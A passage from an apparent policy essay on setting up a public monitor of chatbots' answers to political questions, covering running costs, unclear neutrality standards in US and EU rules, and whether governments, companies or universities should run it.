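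They concede that monitoring is "costly and complex", and the 2024 election study cost over $33,000 for less than four months. A larger system need not be prohibitively expensive. Asking ten models 60 questions on each of 20 topics, once a day in five languages, takes 60,000 requests a day. At half a cent each, that is about $110,000 a year. Staff would cost more than the requests, since people have to check the scores in every language. The main obstacle is testing apps. One browser program can send only about 1,200 requests a day, so a public monitor would probably have to rely mainly on APIs.

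Unclear standards are a more serious problem for the rules than for the monitoring. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the "unbiased AI principles" in a draft of GSA's clause. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, contractors would have to ensure under that draft that a system was unbiased, while an earlier version asked only for commercial efforts. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists two missed deadlines for the technical standards on high-risk systems and only one standard published so far.

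A monitor can collect answers before anyone agrees on what neutrality means. If it publishes the full texts, a tenants' union and a landlords' association can each score them with their own codebook and measure change over time.

Deciding who should run it is harder. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that governments should take the lead, because civil society lacks capacity and access, and companies have little incentive to share what they know. Governments can also compel access. Under the 2026 amendment, the EU's AI Office can order companies to keep data and to open certain systems to inspection, including chatbots whose maker also developed the model. But it can use these powers only to enforce the act, a much narrower purpose than recording how chatbots answer political questions.

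A government also has a stake in how chatbots describe it. The American neutrality rules come from the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and an agency that enforced such an order would have trouble persuading its opponents that its monitor was impartial. Companies have the same conflict of interest over their own products. It would probably be best to use public funds to pay several universities to collect answers independently, with no ministry or AI company able to change the questions or delay publication. If one university made a mistake or came under pressure, comparing its records with the others' would expose the difference.
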